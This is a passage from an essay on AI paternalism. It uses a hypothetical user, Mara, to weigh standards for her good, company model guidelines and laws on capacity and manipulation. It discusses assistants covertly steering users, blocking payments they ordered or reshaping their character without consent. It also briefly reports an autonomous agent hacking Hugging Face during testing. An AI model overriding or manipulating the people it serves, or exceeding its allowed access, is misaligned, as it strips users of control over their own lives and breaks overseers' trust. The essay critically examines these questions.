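An AI that judges nobody and gives people as many options as possible doesn't avoid the problem. A drone that tried to keep its pilot's options open might keep hovering when the pilot wanted to land. Counting options also requires a judgment about which ones matter. Cutting an apple into eight pieces gives a person more things to pick up, but takes away the chance to have it whole. To protect Mara's options, her assistant would have to decide whether the money in her account gave her more of them than the friends who would take her in if she lost her job.

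Extrapolated volition uses the person's own mind as the standard of correctness, but it still depends on her present idea of good reasoning, which might be mistaken. This is because it has to exclude arguments that manipulate her, and it does so using conditions that she would endorse.

This regress shows that nobody can justify a standard without assuming something, but not that every assumption is equally good. Arbital points out that someone confused about the nature of numbers would still know that the number of apples on a table isn't a paperclip. In the same way, we can reject some standards for judging Mara's good, such as her bank's profit, without having proved which one is right.

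Several reasonable standards remain, and there is a practical argument for using Mara's own. If she is wrong, she mostly damages her own life, whereas a developer's error would affect everyone who used its product. Her standard also requires little of other people, while other people's standards would require her to change. This argument assumes that it matters how far errors spread and who bears them. Someone who cared only about how well lives go on average might accept a standard imposed on everyone if it was right often enough.

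### When no option is correct yet

So far the argument has assumed that there is a correct answer to how generous Mara should be, even if nobody can find it. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices have no correct answer until the person choosing supplies one. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) uses a choice between two charities to show that the usual ways of comparing two options, as better, worse or equally good, leave out a possibility.

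When neither of two charities seems better, they still may not be equally good. If they were, a slight improvement to one, such as a hundred extra mosquito nets, would make it the better choice, and often it doesn't. The two can still be comparable. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they differ greatly in kind, each is better in some respects, and overall they belong in the same range. Mara's two aims, helping her friends and buying a house, may be like this. If they were exactly equal in value to her, a slightly cheaper mortgage would make buying the house the better choice, and it probably wouldn't.

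Chang holds that a person facing such a choice can respond rationally in two ways. She can commit to one option, putting herself behind it and so giving it a value for her that it didn't have before. Or she can drift, choosing an option for the reasons in its favour without putting herself behind it. If Mara faces such a choice, neither more lending nor more saving is correct before she commits, and an assistant that overrides her isn't correcting a mistake.

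Mara's assistant can't commit for her either. Chang argues that even a perfect prediction of a person's commitment can't replace it, because the extra value comes from the person actually making it. She describes a hiring committee that falsely tells its software it has committed to valuing productivity. The software then gives productivity more weight and ranks later candidates whom the committee would have found hard to choose between. Likewise, if the assistant assumed that Mara had put the house first, it would class every later loan as a plain error, although she had never made that decision. Chang would instead have a machine recognise hard choices, hand them to people and apply their answers afterwards.

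Many people will object that Mara may simply not know yet which option is better, in which case a correct answer exists and a wiser judge could find it. Chang replies that a choice can be hard even when nothing is unknown. Someone tasting two teas knows exactly how much she likes each at that moment, and may still judge that neither is better and that they aren't equal. This is persuasive about tea, but Chang admits that choices in which we have this kind of authority about our own tastes tend to be trivial. A critic can accept the tea example and still deny that the point extends to careers and friendships.

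Even if Chang is right, not every choice is hard in her sense. An account that pays less interest and offers nothing in return is just worse. Someone has to judge which of Mara's choices are between options that are on a par, and an assistant could always justify interfering by classifying a choice as easy.

### Contesting, undoing and choosing among standards

People who can't agree on a standard may still agree on procedures that limit the damage when a judge is wrong. One is a right to contest, like Alice's right to take a dispute to her chosen friend. Someone hearing Mara's appeal against a blocked payment could ask whether she had agreed to the block, had the capacity to decide and knew the facts, without having to settle whether generosity is a flaw. Answering these questions also requires standards, but people disagree about those much less. A right to contest offers little protection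 against covert steering, because people don't notice that they are being steered.

Another procedure permits only interference that people can undo. The assistant could delay Mara's loan overnight but not empty the account she lends from. This rule isn't neutral either, because a short delay can do permanent harm. If her friend's rent is due today, the friend may lose the flat. The rule could also favour paternalism in grave cases, since a person can recover from a temporary restraint but not from death. A change to someone's character counts as reversible only if she keeps a reason to reverse it, or if someone she chose beforehand can reverse it for her.

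The remaining procedure is to let several standards operate side by side. *Positive Alignment* leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing (it lists individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions and combinations of them), how they should decide, and who would be accountable if a system failed. But it holds that a central authority's attempt to define the good life would end in paternalism or authoritarianism. It proposes instead that companies should separate a model's abilities from the values that guide it, so that people could choose the values from a market of competing providers. Communities could adapt a set of values or leave for another, and new bodies would settle disputes between systems that followed different standards.

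Under this arrangement Mara could choose an assistant that encouraged saving, and her neighbour could choose one that encouraged giving, without either having to prove the other wrong. But some people would choose for others. In one example from *Positive Alignment*, a parent buys a home-schooling package from an educational charity, and the child, whose values the package would shape, has no say. The options might also be less varied than they looked. *Positive Alignment* reports research by Sorensen and colleagues in which standard training methods made models' answers less varied and less like the range of human opinion, so packages built on the same few models might have much in common.

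The right to leave would also be useless to someone whose assistant had secretly removed her wish to leave. Every provider would therefore have to follow the same rule against changing people without their agreement, and someone would have to set it.

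## Who sets the standard now?

No single body has set such a rule. As of December 2026, AI companies publish their own accounts of how their models should treat people's choices, and a patchwork of laws limits what others may do to a competent adult. The companies' documents cover most of what an assistant like Mara's would say and do. The laws carry more force, but lawmakers wrote most of them to address other dangers.

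### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published on 22 January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character.

Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", a boundary close to Feinberg's. In its low-stakes example, a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude may object but should then try to fix it the programmer's way.

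Anthropic also asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for them. Claude should instead draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life. Anthropic summarises that wisdom as a dislike of flattery, manipulation and enabling unhealthy patterns, but also of paternalism and moralising.

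This makes people in general the judge, which works where they agree. Hardly anyone, for example, thinks flattery is good for a person. But many religious traditions would praise Mara's lending, while a debt counsellor might call it an unhealthy pattern that her assistant should not enable. Claude would have to choose between these descriptions, so it would again be relying on its own judgment.

Under Claude's constitution, when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Welfare clearly takes priority when a life is at risk. Even if the business that deployed it has limited it to other subjects, Claude should then refer the person to emergency services or give basic safety information, though she can still ignore the advice.

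Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and has no wish to learn programming. If a person has said that she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should take that into account. Claude has to guess what she would endorse, but a wrong guess here usually does little more harm than giving her an unwanted lesson.

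Anthropic wants Claude to influence people's beliefs only through legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. One warning sign of manipulation is that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence, or expects the person to be upset to learn of it. These standards apply to well-meant influence too, so they would forbid Claude to weaken Mara's generosity with covert hints.

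Anthropic words one protection more narrowly than its general standard. Businesses that deploy Claude can't make it manipulate users against their interests. A bank could argue that this wording lets it manipulate Mara into saving because doing so serves her interests, though the general standard would still rule this out.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation and human agency.

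*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new passage on paternalism. OpenAI wants its models to look beyond literal instructions, but warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model may consider how a user would respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she might regret it. But it may not treat its prediction of her choice as "a decision the user has already made."

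OpenAI has in effect adopted the objection to acting on behalf of an idealised Mara. It had taken a similar position on humanity as a whole in March 2026, when *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explained that the company doesn't want models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative, partly out of respect for human autonomy.

One of OpenAI's new examples is almost the same as the case of Alice's diet. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French report on the revision, describes a user who has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. When she later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask her one question and place the order if she confirms she wants an exception. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask.

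The approach in the example respects her later self and interprets her earlier instruction sensibly. But the question comes while she is craving chocolate, so it protects her less than the 24-hour delay that would suit Alice. A harder case would be a user who confirms an exception twenty nights in a row. She may have changed her mind about sweets without saying so, or she may still want to avoid them and be giving in every evening. The fondant example supports Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

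OpenAI has also given the model rules for using what it remembers about people. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model comparing job offers may use priorities a person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Mara's assistant could likewise say, "I'm assuming that the house comes first," and let her correct it. According to Clubic, the model should still give a self-described committed Democrat both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless he asks for a partisan view.

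When the model acts for someone, it has to stay within the limits she set, even if exceeding them would benefit her. For example, if she sets a $4,000 budget for a business trip, it may not spend more to get a better arrangement.

Concern for welfare carries more weight when a life is at risk or the person is mentally ill or young. Versions of the Model Spec from 2025 told the assistant not to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania, and Infobae reports that an August 2026 revision clarified how models should deal with teenagers. Mara's case does not involve a risk to life, mental illness or a young person.

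### What the two documents mean for Mara

Under either document, Mara's assistant could show her how much her friends have repaid, argue that she should lend less, and then send the loan. Neither company would want it to block an ordinary payment she had ordered, secretly steer her, or try to change her character without her agreement.

The answer is less clear if a bank supplies the assistant. Both companies let businesses that build products on their models restrict what the models do. Anthropic asks Claude to follow unusual restrictions, as a new employee would, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. A bank could probably have the assistant decline to send loans to friends, and Mara would have to send the money another way.

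Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires qualified human oversight of decisions affecting people's finances, and disclosure of AI use to those affected. A bank that used Claude to decide which of Mara's payments to block would have to involve a qualified person and tell her that it used AI, but it would not need her agreement.

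These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, and that an autonomous OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not live up to its constitution. Each company can also rewrite its document at will. OpenAI did so in August and again in October, and Mara had no vote on either revision.

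### Unwise choices and the law

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which defines capacity in England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because she makes an unwise decision. The Act's code of practice gives the example of a man with a history of mental health problems who spends savings on a camper van to travel around Scotland. His nurse thinks the plan unwise because it will interrupt his care, but he understands what he is doing, so the decision is his.

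Courts have applied the principle when far more was at stake. In 2015, the Court of Protection heard the case of a woman refusing kidney dialysis after an overdose. Treatment would probably have saved her life, but she feared growing old and poor and thought she had lost her "sparkle". The judge accepted that many people would be horrified by her reasons and that the decision could be called unwise. He found that she had capacity and could refuse, and she died soon afterwards. Arneson finds it absurd that nobody may stop Tom, his Pouting Young Adult, but English law reached a similar result here.

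The word "merely" allows outsiders to question someone's capacity in some cases. Under the code, a series of unwise decisions that exposes her to serious harm or exploitation can be a reason to look into it. Mara's loans might justify a question from her bank if a stranger were draining her account, but they would not justify concluding that she can't decide. The Act protects people from liability when they act in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity, but a company that overrode Mara could not use that protection.

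The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further. Its Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In a 2014 interpretation, the committee that monitors the convention rejected taking away someone's right to decide after testing her decision-making skills. It held that other people should support her decisions instead. If serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, they should act on the best interpretation of her "will and preferences", which must replace judgments about her "best interests". The committee also defended a right to take risks and make mistakes.

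The English Act still applies a best-interests standard once someone lacks capacity, although it requires the decision-maker to consider that person's wishes, beliefs and values. The committee's interpretation carries authority but does not bind governments, and many psychiatrists reject it. They ask whose will a doctor should follow when a delirious patient refuses treatment that she would ordinarily want.

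The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that when a person's "will" and "preferences" conflict, others should generally follow her will. By "will" he means her lasting and fairly coherent values, and by "preferences" he means what she is inclined to do at the moment. This rule suits the patients who told Gergel and colleagues that illness distorted their thinking. It would be dangerous for Alice's assistant to apply it, because the assistant could call her diet her will and her wish for a burger a mere preference.

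### The ban on manipulative AI

Mental capacity law protects Mara from people who overrule her openly. An assistant that steers her covertly lets her make every decision herself, so she needs a law about influence. The closest is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices and has applied since February 2025. Its first prohibition covers an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

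1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to someone else.

Months of covert hints that made Mara stop lending could meet the first three requirements. The fourth, harm, is harder to meet because she would end up with more money. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban discuss a similar case, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up bad habits such as smoking. The Commission thinks the ban doesn't apply, because the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on the regulator's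 reading of the harm requirement, manipulation that benefits the person is largely outside the ban.

Mara's lawyer could argue that she suffered significant harm. The Act recognises psychological harm, and harm can build up over time, so the loss of several close friendships might count. The Act also covers harm to other people, so the ban might apply to the assistant if a friend lost her flat because Mara stopped lending. Mara's claim that someone had secretly remade her character would still not be enough for the ban to apply.

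There is a reasonable case for the harm requirement. Article 5 carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and lawmakers would not want to impose them for harmless manipulation, such as a manipulative reminder to drink water. But the requirement also makes good results a defence, which is how a paternalist would justify the manipulation. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 left this prohibition unchanged. In later negotiations, lawmakers sought to extend Article 5, but to AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

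Other laws on influence apply even without harm, but they cover fewer situations. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate users or impair their ability to decide freely. It defines platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, so a private assistant usually isn't covered.

English courts can cancel a gift or contract obtained through undue influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given her property to the religious order she had joined. The mother superior had pressured nobody for her own profit and had spent most of the money on charity. The court still held that the influence could have been grounds for cancelling the gifts, but the woman lost because she had waited too long to complain. The doctrine therefore covers well-meaning influence that Article 5 would not. But it undoes transactions, and Mara's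 assistant would not have taken anything that a court could order it to return.

### Legal protection for the mind

Some lawmakers have tried to protect the mind itself, as Bublitz and Merkel proposed. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and psychological integrity. The amendment also requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

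Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, had bought an Emotiv headset that records the brain's electrical activity. He complained that Emotiv, an American company, stored his recordings and that he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. The court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to assess the device.

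UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Governments have no legal duty to follow it, but it asks them to protect mental privacy and insist on explicit consent. It also warns against using the technology on children for non-medical purposes and against using it to monitor employees' productivity.

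Both measures respond to devices that read or alter the nervous system. Mara's assistant does not need one, because it can infer her motives from bank records and influence them with words. Chile's protection of psychological integrity is broad enough that a court could extend it to an assistant, but the Girardi ruling concerned data that a company had collected and did not decide whether someone may change another person's character through conversation.

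### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly argued about whether people should hand decisions to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer meant losing all control over the future, AI was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

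Three days later, the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* gives the text of his post. He pointed out that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted that claim, but argued that even if it were true, people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He said the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

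Amodei distinguished governing society from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and had mixed views about automating such tasks. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, including a statement in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That statement may be consistent with his distinction if he meant particular tasks, but deciding who gets a hospital bed could be either a task or an act of government.

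Like Feinberg's, his argument doesn't depend on whether the person in charge chooses well. It would also count against using the efficiency standard to decide who may run Mara's life. But the dispute was more about how society is governed than about anyone's character. Some of the reasons for democracy, such as giving citizens an equal say over one another, don't apply to a woman deciding what to do with her own salary. Extending Amodei's conclusion to her requires a claim like Feinberg's, that her life is hers to run.

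He came closest to her situation when he discussed automation. He wrote that people may prefer to do some things themselves even if AI does them better, and that no single decision-maker should settle such matters. Society, governments and companies would decide some of them, and individuals would decide others as consumers. He did not discuss what happens if the AI has shaped the preferences individuals express.

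### What no rule yet covers

No law clearly forbids an assistant from secretly improving a competent adult's character through conversation alone, if she ends up better off. The developers' documents would forbid it, but Mara can't enforce them as she could a statute. A company that has published no such document, or someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home, hasn't made her even that promise.

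Existing rules apply to specific events, such as a decision, a transaction or a recording. EU data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and a blocked payment might qualify. A year of slightly slanted conversations contains no such decision. Nobody has to measure how far an assistant has moved its users' values, so a company could slightly change the values of millions of people without intending to or finding out.

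Dutch law sets conditions for psychiatric self-binding directives, but no comparable law applies when people ask an AI assistant to change them or hold them to a goal. If Alice asks to be held to her diet, or Mara asks to become less generous, the company's terms and the model's training determine how long the instruction lasts, whether she can cancel it and who settles a dispute.

The law has few remedies for a change in someone's character. A court can order a company to delete data, repay money or change its product. If Mara discovered after five years that her assistant had made her thrifty, the court could award her damages but could not make her generous again, and by then she might not want to be.
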